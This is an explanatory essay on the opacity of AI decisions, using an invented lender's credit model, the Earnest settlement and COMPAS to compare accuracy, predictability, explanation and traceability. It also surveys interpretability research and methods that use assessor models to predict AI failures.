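# Opacity in AI decision-making: predicting, explaining and tracing automated decisions

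## What makes an AI decision opaque?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, whom to interview for a job and which offenders are likely to reoffend. Such a decision is opaque when the people concerned cannot find out how the system reached it. This is usually true of the applicant, often of the bank clerk who passes on the refusal and, with some systems, of the engineers who built them.

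Opacity is different from error. An opaque system may be right nearly every time, and a rule that a lender publishes in full may predict repayment poorly. Opacity can also arise in several kinds of system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a law-review article (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), applies one framework to models that score people, language models that write recommendations, and agents that carry out a series of actions for an operator. Scoring models are the easiest of the three to analyze.

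### From inputs to a decision

Accion's *Credit Scoring* (2024), a guide for financial service providers, roughly defines a credit score as a number that predicts how likely a client is, relative to others, to do something such as repay a loan. When the scoring model learns from data, nobody writes its formula by hand. Developers collect records of past borrowers, which include some facts known when each one applied (the inputs) and whether that borrower repaid. A training program starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights, which set how much each input counts. It computes a guess for every past borrower, compares the guesses with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. After many rounds, the errors stop shrinking and the developers freeze the weights. The formula with these fixed weights is the trained model. A computer then applies it to a new applicant's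 details and produces a number between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as her chance of repaying.

A hypothetical lender's model produces these scores. The figures keep the arithmetic easy, but a real lender would be unlikely to lend at such odds.

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 0.70 | Loan |
| Short time at current address only | 0.65 | Loan |
| One missed payment only | 0.50 | Loan |
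| Both marks | 0.30 | Refusal |

The lender refuses anyone below 0.40. One applicant has both marks, so she gets no loan.

A missed payment alone lowers the applicant's score by 0.20, and a short stay alone lowers it by 0.05. If these penalties simply added up, having both would lower her score by 0.25 to 0.45, which is enough for a loan. Instead, the model subtracts 0.40, leaving her at 0.30. The effect of each mark depends on whether the other is present, which is impossible in a formula that only adds up fixed penalties.

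The refusal resulted from a threshold of 0.40, which the lender chose and the training did not determine. Had the lender chosen 0.25, the same applicant with the same score would have received the loan. *Credit Scoring* (2003), a guide for banks, states that a score can estimate the probability of a bad outcome and sort clear cases from borderline ones, but cannot approve or reject a loan.

When a real lender refuses an application, the reason may lie in a fixed rule, a model or a person's decision. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the terms of a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates the settlement to 10 July 2025. Earnest had fixed "knockout rules" that turned away anyone who missed a threshold, sometimes before they had submitted a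 full application. Its models produced an interest rate and a score that recommended approval or refusal. Until 2018 staff could override the recommendation, and the Attorney General alleges that Earnest had no practice for recording these overrides. Earnest denies the allegations.

### Burrell's three sources of opacity

In her 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the scale and complexity of what models learn. The philosopher John Danaher discusses her argument in *What's happening inside the black box?*, a 2016 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, and admits that he had been conflating the three. The distinction matters because addressing one source of opacity does little to address the others.

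Secrecy is the simplest cause of opacity. Google does not disclose exactly how it ranks web pages, partly to keep competitors from copying the method and partly to keep site owners from manipulating it. Whoever keeps a system secret can disclose how it works, and where full publication would do harm, an auditor can examine it on the public's behalf.

COMPAS, a tool that some US courts consult at sentencing, is opaque almost entirely because its method is secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes it as a statistical model that anyone with statistical training could assess, given access, but its maker withholds the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It allowed the tool but required written warnings and forbade judges to let the score determine a sentence. In a study by Dressel and Farid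 that Rost cites, the secret method was only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting who would reoffend.

Cofone and Strandburg think the usual defences of secrecy are weaker than they sound. They argue that disclosure invites harmful gaming only when four conditions all hold: the inputs are loose stand-ins for what the lender wants to measure, applicants can change them, the change is worth the effort or expense, and it raises the score without making the applicant a better risk. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so that input doesn't meet the second condition. Time at an address is harder to rule out. A longer stay would raise the refused applicant's score from 0.30 to 0.50, which gives her a reason to put off a move even if staying makes her no likelier to repay. Trade secrecy is unnecessary for a developer who builds a system to order for a government, because the contract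 already covers the developer's costs.

Disclosure can also be partial. In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA published the formula for its new score, so that people can calculate their own. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the points for all twelve criteria, including up to 264 for a record free of payment defaults and up to 94 for twenty years at the same address. But Vogt's *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet* points out that the bank still makes the decision, using its own rules and additional data. According to *Neuer Schufa Score*, shortly after the launch only about a quarter of the firms that had used SCHUFA's older industry scores were using the new one, and firms have until the end of 2028 to switch. On 30 September 2026, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) carried a report that SCHUFA also works with scores consumers cannot see. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik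 an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that firms receive extra credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejects the charge of opacity.

Most people cannot read code or statistics, so even complete disclosure would not help them understand an AI decision. Danaher suggests teaching programming in schools and training journalists who can explain technical material. A quicker remedy is to call in experts. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), drawing on the legal scholar Chesterman, notes that governments and judges can do this when a system is complicated but explicable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), following Burrell, makes the point that this kind of opacity depends on the reader as much as on the machine. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) use the example of a linear regression, which multiplies each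 input by a weight and adds up the results. A reasonably skilled user can see how the data lead to the output, but a layperson shown the weights will probably learn nothing. So even an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, can be opaque to the applicant whose case it decides.

Scale and complexity make models opaque to experts as well. Danaher quotes Burrell on models that handle billions or trillions of examples, each with thousands or tens of thousands of properties. An engineer could print out every weight and check every multiplication without finding anything a person would recognise as a reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, quotes Burrell's explanation that the mathematics of optimising over so many dimensions does not match "the demands of human-scale reasoning". In the invented lender's formula, two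 marks that aggravate each other are easy to grasp, but ten thousand inputs would form nearly fifty million pairs that might do the same, in addition to larger combinations. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) also separates the difficulty of following what a model has learned from the difficulty of following how training led there.

Neither a disclosure law nor a better-educated public would remove this kind of opacity. Danaher thinks the only remedy is to redesign the system so that it does not rely on such mechanisms, which for the lender means using a simpler model. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) treats it as well known that more accurate models are harder to interpret, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that a simpler model often performs only slightly worse, and that whoever picks the complicated one controls how much opacity comes with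 it. If they are right, complexity is partly a choice, and a lender cannot simply use it as an excuse. Even the owner of a complex model can disclose what the developers built it to achieve and what data they trained it on.

### Accuracy, predictability, explanation and traceability

"Understanding" an AI decision can mean being able to predict the world with the system, predict what the system will do, explain an output, or trace a decision. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee any of the others.

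Predictive accuracy is how often a system's outputs match the facts, such as whether a borrower repays. A score that states a probability is naturally tested on a group. About seventy of every hundred applicants given a 0.70 probability of repaying should repay. A lender might rent a model from a vendor that retrains it every night, keeps no old versions and returns only a number. The scores may be excellent, but the lender cannot predict the next one, explain the last one or reproduce yesterday's.

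Predictability is how well an observer can anticipate what the system will output. A loan broker who has submitted several hundred applications may notice that those with two particular marks are always refused. He can then forecast a refusal without having seen the model, and his forecast would be just as good if the model were bad at spotting risky borrowers. But he can't tell his client why she was refused, and he has no record of how the lender handled her case. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare telling a refused loan applicant that the algorithm output a "no" to telling a child "because I said so".

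An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced a particular output. It is possible, though unusual, to have one without the other three. Suppose the lender drew lots among its borderline applicants, much as New York City uses random numbers together with priority rules to allocate school places. "You were on the borderline and your number was not drawn" would be a complete and true explanation of a refusal. But nobody could have predicted the refusal, the draw carries no information about who will repay, and nobody could reconstruct the decision if the lender had thrown the numbers away.

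A justification, as Gyevnar and colleagues use the word, states why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. "Missed payments are a bad sign" would justify the refusal even if the missed payment had not affected the score.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, settings, steps and people produced a decision. Suppose the lender has filed the applicant's inputs, the model version, the score of 0.30, the threshold of 0.40 and the name of the employee who sent the letter. It can run the same version on the same inputs and get 0.30 again. But it cannot tell from the file why the two marks together lower the score by 0.40 when separately they lower it by 0.25, or whether 70% of people with a score of 0.30 fail to repay. If the lender has since replaced the model, the file is also little help in predicting future scores.

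Transparency means that information about a system's data, design, operation and use is available to those who need it. It can serve all four purposes but does not by itself achieve any of them. In *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the European Parliament, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019) stress that disclosure to an auditor counts as transparency, even without publication. They also hold that an explanation requires information beyond the system itself, so handing over the code and training data is not enough to explain a decision.

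### What each party would want to know

The refused applicant would probably first ask whether the missed payment was hers and whether the lender has the right date for her move. She would then want to know what counted against her and what she could change, whatever the law entitles her to hear. Formal methods for answering this include feature attributions, which divide responsibility among the inputs, and counterfactuals, which state what change would have reversed the outcome. In her case, it is enough to say that she would have got the loan with only one of the two marks against her. This answer meets Besold and Uckelman's three conditions for a practical explanation: it should bear on the asker's purpose, help the asker act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true.

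Earnest's letters allegedly failed the last condition. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, employees chose reasons for refusal from a drop-down menu that omitted some of the models' inputs, and they picked another reason when the real one was missing. A tool for generating reasons sometimes failed, and an employee then had to work out, "without insight" into the model, why it had declined someone.

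The lender mainly wants to know whether 0.30 is right, which is hard to measure. Because the lender refuses everyone below 0.40, it can't find out whether those people would have repaid unless it lends to some of them. It would also want to know whether its staff keep to the threshold.

An auditor needs to see many decisions at once. Until September 2017 one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate of the applicant's college, and the Attorney General alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. An honest letter to one applicant would not have revealed such a disparity. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, similarly argues that explaining a single refusal of public benefits can leave biased data and the influence of private vendors hidden. Cofone and Strandburg propose that decision-makers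 disclose error rates for each group, which would not help applicants game the system or competitors copy it. They would treat suspicious patterns as grounds for demanding further disclosure.

A court has to assign responsibility. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, whose user has good reason to accept its output, from an accountable one, which lets people allocate blame when the output is wrong. A judge would ask which version of the model ran, who set the threshold, whether an employee could have intervened, and whether the letter gave the real reason. Suppose the missed payment was a clerical error and the applicant sues. She must show that the error caused the refusal, and *Liability regimes in the age of AI* predicts that opacity will remain one of the most critical obstacles for claimants at this step. The proof is easy with the invented figures, because she scores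 0.65 without the missed payment and gets the loan. Against a real lender, she might have only the refusal letter and no way to learn what the model would have produced from the correct record.

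## Why has research put prediction ahead of explanation?

It is broadly true that research has put prediction ahead of explanation. Researchers publish most of the newest AI work at conferences, and papers about explaining AI systems make up only a few per cent of what the leading ones accept. But one kind of explanation research is growing very fast, and papers on other topics are not necessarily about accuracy.

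### How much research is about explanation?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to identify explainability papers at three machine-learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR), and then at a computer-vision conference (CVPR) and a language conference (ACL). Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted papers from all five by keyword. One of their labels is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally. A third count comes from a LessWrong forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to read titles and abstracts.

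| Count | Papers on explanation | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshkovitz and colleagues: ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, 2023 to 2025 editions | 617 | about 17,700 | 3.5% |
| The same method, ACL 2025 | 108 | 1,978 | 5.5% |
| The same method, CVPR 2025 | 79 | 2,871 | 2.8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*: interpretability, 2019 to 2026 | 657 | 55,794 | 1.2% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban: mechanistic interpretability, 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.5% |

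The total of 17,700 is the sum of Khanbayov and Kurban's yearly figures. The shares differ mainly because the counts use different definitions. The LessWrong count puts ordinary explainable-AI papers in a separate class and includes only interpretability work that bears on AI safety. Keyword searches miss some relevant papers because, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out, some papers do mechanistic work without using the term. None of these counts covers spending or staff.

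The number of mechanistic interpretability papers rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, far faster than the conferences grew. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 405 papers on transparency and explainability at six conferences in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. At three of those conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, the number of accepted papers rose by about 38% in the same year. Explanation as a whole may therefore be a shrinking share of research, even though one branch of it is growing quickly. Safety researchers have not neglected it, since interpretability is the largest of the 17 areas in the LessWrong count.

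To study what the field rewards, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 for their 2022 paper *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They went sentence by sentence, noting which qualities were presented as merits of the work, and identified 59 values. Performance was the most common, and generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also near the top. Nearly all the papers promoted measurable results, while user rights and ethical principles rarely appeared. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed any harm it might do. The sample predates today's chatbots, and an author who doesn't mention a value may still hold it.

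### Prediction and explanation as separate aims

The statistician Leo Breiman described the split in his 2001 paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. Statisticians in one culture assume a form for the mechanism inside, such as a linear formula plus random noise, then fit the formula to data and draw conclusions from its coefficients. Those in the other culture treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts the outcomes of cases it has not seen.

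Breiman belonged to the second culture, which he estimated at about 2% of statisticians. He complained that the majority drew confident conclusions about nature from formulas that might describe it badly. On this view, testing predictions is partly a way to correct bad explanations. Anyone who claims to know why borrowers default should be able to predict better than chance which ones will.

But the test is imperfect, because the formula that predicts best need not be the true one. Galit Shmueli set out the reason in *To Explain or to Predict?*, a 2010 paper that splits the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

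expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the part of the outcome that no formula using these inputs could predict. Bias is how far the fitted formula is off on average, and estimation variance is how much its forecasts would change with a different sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to get the bias to zero, while someone who wants to predict cares only about the total error from all three and will accept some bias if that lowers the variance by more.

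A false formula can predict better than the true one. Suppose a lender forecasts how many dollars each borrower will repay. Each child in the household lowers the amount by $20, chance events vary it with a standard deviation of $500, and the number of children has a variance of 1 that the lender's other inputs do not account for. Leaving children out makes the formula false and raises the average squared error by 20², or 400. Including them means estimating the $20 from past borrowers, which adds about 500² divided by the number of borrowers. With 100 borrowers that is 2,500, so the false formula predicts better. The two predict equally well at 625 borrowers, and with 10,000 the true formula adds far less error. Noisy data, weak effects, overlapping inputs and small samples all favour the false formula.

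Large datasets mostly remove that problem, but a predictive model can still use anything correlated with the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to estimate a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of asthma. The researchers concluded that these patients usually got prompt, aggressive treatment for lung problems, and that this treatment lowered their risk of dying. The model scored well on its test data because those patients had received the same pattern of care, but it would have badly underestimated the risk to an asthma patient who had not yet been treated.

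Finding causes usually takes experiments. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, note that most data in health and the social sciences come from observing people, since experiments on them are often impractical or unethical. A lender can't make randomly chosen borrowers miss payments to see who defaults. But it can collect millions of repayment records almost for free, which is all the data a predictive model needs.

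### Accuracy comes with a score

In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), David Donoho credits much of the success of predictive modelling to the common task framework, a term he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. An organiser publishes training data that includes the correct answer for each case, and competitors use it to build prediction rules. A referee then scores each rule on cases the competitors have never seen. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, adopted the framework in the 1980s for work on speech and language, where earlier funders felt that impressive demonstrations had misled them. The best-known later example is the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for better predictions of how customers would rate films.

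A shared score lets researchers make progress without knowing why the best method works. A student can find out the same afternoon whether an idea works, a reviewer can compare two methods without understanding either, and small gains by researchers who have never met add up.

Researchers who work on explanation have no standard way to judge their results. Sokol and Flach (2021) observe in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that engineers treat predictive performance as something they can measure and compare everywhere, whereas a good explanation depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Stanford HAI reports that the standardised data needed to track progress in explainability do not exist.

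Even faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output, has several rival tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe three for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered. One scrambles the model's weights to see whether the map changes, another alters the highlighted parts of the image, and the third retrains the model without them. A method can pass one test and fail another. In their survey of 34 people who had used such methods, 44% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. About half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it.

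Conference papers have the same weakness. Of the 617 that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% offered a new method, but only 11% formally defined their goal and 11% reported a study with human users. These figures are rough, because the language model's answers matched the authors' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share with human evaluation at 0.7% across the wider literature. That is probably too low, because it counts human evaluations only among 237 papers whose wording suggested claims about human understanding and assumes all the others had none. Even among those 237, 46% did not test their explanations on people.

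Deep learning also ran ahead of its theory and did very well, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that it had a clear signal of progress, because accuracy on shared tests kept rising. Without such a signal, another hundred explanation methods would mostly add to the confusion. Their argument seems stronger than the objection, though their own paper contains a partial exception. Counterfactual explanations have a precise objective, the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, so researchers can score them. Even a correct counterfactual may be useless to an applicant, for example if the change it identifies is being ten years older.

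### What companies pay for

Companies have more reason to buy accuracy than explanation. A lender, for example, loses money when its forecast is wrong, while an unexplained refusal mostly harms the applicant. In a survey by McKinsey and the AI Index, which did not cover China, 74% of organisations in 2025 called inaccuracy a relevant risk of AI, up from 60% a year earlier, while 36% said the same of explainability, down from 40%. Organisations were also more likely to be actively working to reduce inaccuracy (71%) than problems with explainability (23%).

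Companies can also make money by keeping a model secret. A vendor would struggle to charge a court system every year for a rule short enough to fit on an index card. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that companies profit from the intellectual property in opaque models, and that the sellers often aren't held accountable for the quality of individual predictions.

The same companies now do much of the research. Stanford HAI reports that industry produces over 90% of notable AI models and that the most capable are also the least transparent, as developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and the number of weights. It also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what developers disclose about large general-purpose models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Academics who want to study how a leading model works depend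 on its owner for access. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of influential papers with corporate authors more than doubled between the two periods they studied. This doesn't prove that companies caused the emphasis on performance, which already existed in 2008.

### Does accuracy require opacity?

Many researchers have also believed that they had to give up interpretability to get accurate predictions. Until the 1980s, as Emmert-Streib and colleagues recount, most AI systems applied rules that people could read. The neural networks that later displaced them were more powerful in practice but stored what they had learned as weights that nobody could read. Breiman illustrated the supposed trade-off with school grades. He gave a single decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, his own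 invention, combines the votes of many trees, and he gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

Rudin attacked this belief in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main example is recidivism. An algorithm called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to learn a short list of rules for predicting whether someone would be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On these data the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret tool at issue in *Loomis*. Anyone reading the list can also see that it counts being male against a defendant, and can object.

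Rudin's credit example comes from a 2018 competition set by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Entrants were supposed to build an opaque model to predict who would repay a home-equity loan, and then explain it. Her team found that opaque and interpretable models differed in accuracy by less than 1%, and submitted an interpretable one instead. Rudin and Joanna Radin describe the competition in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019).

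Both examples are cases where a simple rule is somewhat more likely to do well. Untrained volunteers predicted almost as accurately as COMPAS, which suggests that the records contain little pattern for a complicated model to find. When data are mostly noise, a simple rule can match a complex one because both soon reach the limit of what anyone could predict.

Pneumonia is a harder case, and an interpretable model did well there too. The model that revealed the asthma problem was of a type called GA²M, which Weld writes as

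y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ a starting value, each fⱼ a curve for a single input, and each fᵢⱼ a correction for a pair of inputs. The invented lender's model fits this pattern. It starts at 0.70, subtracts the two separate penalties, and subtracts a further 0.15 for anyone with both marks. A real GA²M adds log odds instead of probabilities, so its numbers would look different. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, and doctors could inspect each as a graph. Caruana and colleagues found that models of this kind competed with random forests and neural networks when there were a moderate number of inputs and each meant something to a person. An expert who spots the asthma term can set it to zero. An opaque model trained on the same records might well contain the same error without anyone seeing it.

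Rudin has a more general argument, which starts from an observation by Breiman. Breiman asked readers to imagine choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear formula. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and usually many of them fit the data almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin reasons that if many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. This is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

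The Rashomon effect is less comforting for the refused applicant, because another model, just as accurate, might have given her the loan. Two models that each misjudge 20 of the same 100 people can disagree about as many as 40 of them. If another model would have approved her, a complete explanation of the refusal would have to include why the lender picked this one. The reason might be that the developers happened to train it first.

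More recent comparisons on tables of data, such as loan files, complicate Rudin's claim without refuting it. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Opaque models have improved too. On TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025, models already trained on other tables did best on small datasets, while large collections of decision trees remained strong and neural networks had caught up given enough computing time. In a *Nature* paper the same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that one such pre-trained network, TabPFN, outperformed older methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A lender can't assume that an interpretable model will be as accurate as an opaque one, or that it will be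 much less accurate. It has to train both and compare them, as Emmert-Streib and colleagues recommend, weighing risk and usefulness as well as the error rate.

Rudin's case is weakest for images and language. A missed payment in a loan file means something by itself, but the brightness of a single pixel doesn't, so a reader could see every part of a formula that gave each pixel its own curve and still learn nothing from it. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare patches of a photograph with stored examples, such as a bird's head with the head of a known species. These came close to ordinary networks in accuracy, but they still rely on a network to determine what counts as resemblance. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, concede that large language models have no known interpretable design and that post-hoc methods, which are attempts to explain a model after the fact,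 are often the only option.

Rudin's side is well represented in explanation research. About half of the 617 papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, twice the share devoted mainly to post-hoc explanation. Seven of the nine people in the survey who used only interpretable models said this had helped significantly, compared with 44% of the 34 who used post-hoc methods, though nine volunteers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

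### Attempts to catch up

DARPA, which did much to establish scoring by accuracy, also funded the largest early effort to go beyond it, an explainable AI programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Sokol and Flach, the programme aimed to make models more explainable without losing predictive performance, and to enable people to understand, trust and manage them. David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021) and found that people preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. They improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough, and could hinder it if they took too much effort to read.

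The last finding matters most, since catching errors is a large part of what explanations are for. The preference is weaker evidence, because users might be happier with a system that explains itself even if its explanations were false. Weld cites Koehler's psychological finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim more likely to be true.

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers need to understand how language models work. He wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers don't understand how their own systems work. He described a race to make models interpretable before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or 2027. He urged other companies to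 put more people on the problem and governments to require disclosure of safety practices. Amodei, whose company sells language models, also gave a commercial reason to explain them: opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

"The Urgency of Interpretability" gives Anthropic's goal as having interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. It also describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams, who did not know what it was, had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise comes closer to a common task than most work on explanation, because the organisers knew the right answer in advance and could tell which teams had found it.

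## How far can outputs be predicted without understanding the system?

Most machine learning is used to predict something about the world, such as whether a borrower will repay. A smaller group of researchers tries to predict the behavior of the AI system itself, especially when it will make mistakes. They can do this without looking inside the system, much as the loan broker learned which applications would be refused. Their forecasts are fairly good for ordinary mistakes on familiar kinds of tasks, but worse for unfamiliar tasks and very rare failures.

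### Predictable AI

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names this line of work and sets out a programme for it. The aim is to predict an output's validity, meaning whether it will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable by some measure that people can check. The paper does not propose to forecast every word a language model will write, because people use such models partly to get text they could not have anticipated.

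The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One performs worse on more winding roads, so its passengers can look at a map and decide whether to set out. Two others fail in ways that neither bends nor fog can explain. The paper argues that the first car is preferable because its owner can leave it at home when it is likely to fail.

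A forecast can cover a single answer, the average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or the progress of the whole field over several years. The forecaster can be a person, the system itself or a separate model. People are not very good forecasters. Language models make more errors on questions that people find hard, but users make little use of this when deciding which answers to reject. A system's confidence can be a good guide to whether its answer is correct, although OpenAI found in 2023 that further training, including training on human preferences, made that confidence much less reliable.

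The programme defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster of a given kind, with a given budget, can achieve. With squared error as the measure, this is

unpredictability = min E[(p̂ − v)²]

Here p̂ is the forecast probability of success, and v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. If a system succeeds at random on 70% of tasks, the best forecast is 0.70 every time, which gives an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the failures follow a pattern, a forecaster that can find it will have a lower error.

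*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance. It also puts anticipating a failure, such as a delivery robot not delivering a parcel, ahead of being able to explain it afterwards. A supervisor who can't tell when a system is likely to fail doesn't know when to step in, and legal liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. The paper also points out that the validity of an output can be observed. If a forecaster predicts that an answer will be wrong, somebody can check the answer, whereas a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its output.

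This last argument seems too strong for decisions whose results nobody sees, but it is a real advantage in most testing.

Predictability alone is also easy to achieve, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The paper therefore looks for systems whose results are both good and predictable.

A simple model does not necessarily make mistakes easier to predict. If a lender approved everyone, anyone could predict its decisions and follow its reasoning. But predicting which approvals were mistakes would require predicting who will default, which the lender had failed to do.

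### Training a second model to predict failures

The most direct method is to train a second model, often called an assessor, on the first one's record. Researchers run the first system on many tasks and mark each output as right or wrong. They then train the assessor to predict the probability of success from features that are available before the system runs, such as the task's length or type. The assessor is run on each new task before the system is, and if the predicted probability is too low, the task goes to a person or to another system.

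*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 experiment in which Zhou and others did this for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on tasks that involved putting messy data into a consistent format. The assessor rejected any task it gave less than a 1% chance of success, which avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Without the assessor, GPT-3 would have got about 55 of every 100 tasks right and 45 wrong. The assessor rejected about 21 of the failures and one of the successes, so GPT-3 got 69% of the remaining tasks right.

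GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor than the assessor. For the largest version of GPT-3, the average squared error was 0.096 for the model's confidence and 0.125 for the assessor. But a user has to run GPT-3 to get its confidence, while the assessor can reject a task before anyone pays for an answer.

An assessor normally needs a long record of the system it assesses, which is a problem when developers release new models every few months. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, instead train one general assessor on the results of many earlier models, then run the new model on a small reference set of tasks. The assessor uses those results and the features of a new task to predict whether the new model will succeed. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) also cites work in which small language models predicted the performance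 of larger ones on some tasks.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tries to estimate how hard a task will be for AI agents before any agent attempts it, using descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions. The data cover 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, each a combination of a model and the software through which it acts. On average, each agent attempted each task in its record only 1.2 times, so the data are weak evidence of whether a particular agent would succeed again on the same task.

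All these methods need somebody to mark the outputs, which a lender can do only for the loans it approved.

### Matching abilities to demands

An assessor may learn quirks of its training tasks that don't carry over to others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by describing every task in the same general terms. They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the volume of work. The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters.

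The researchers then run a language model on the questions and plot its success rate against each demand. To isolate one demand, they use only questions on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability on that demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should correctly answer about half the questions at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Adding harder questions would lower its average mark but should leave this number about the same.

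Comparing the two profiles gives a rough forecast. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is lower than the task demands. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a version of Llama trained on the text of the questions, and with an assessor that used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent word meanings.

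AUROC, the measure of an assessor's performance, is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. The reported scores are averages for 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
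| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

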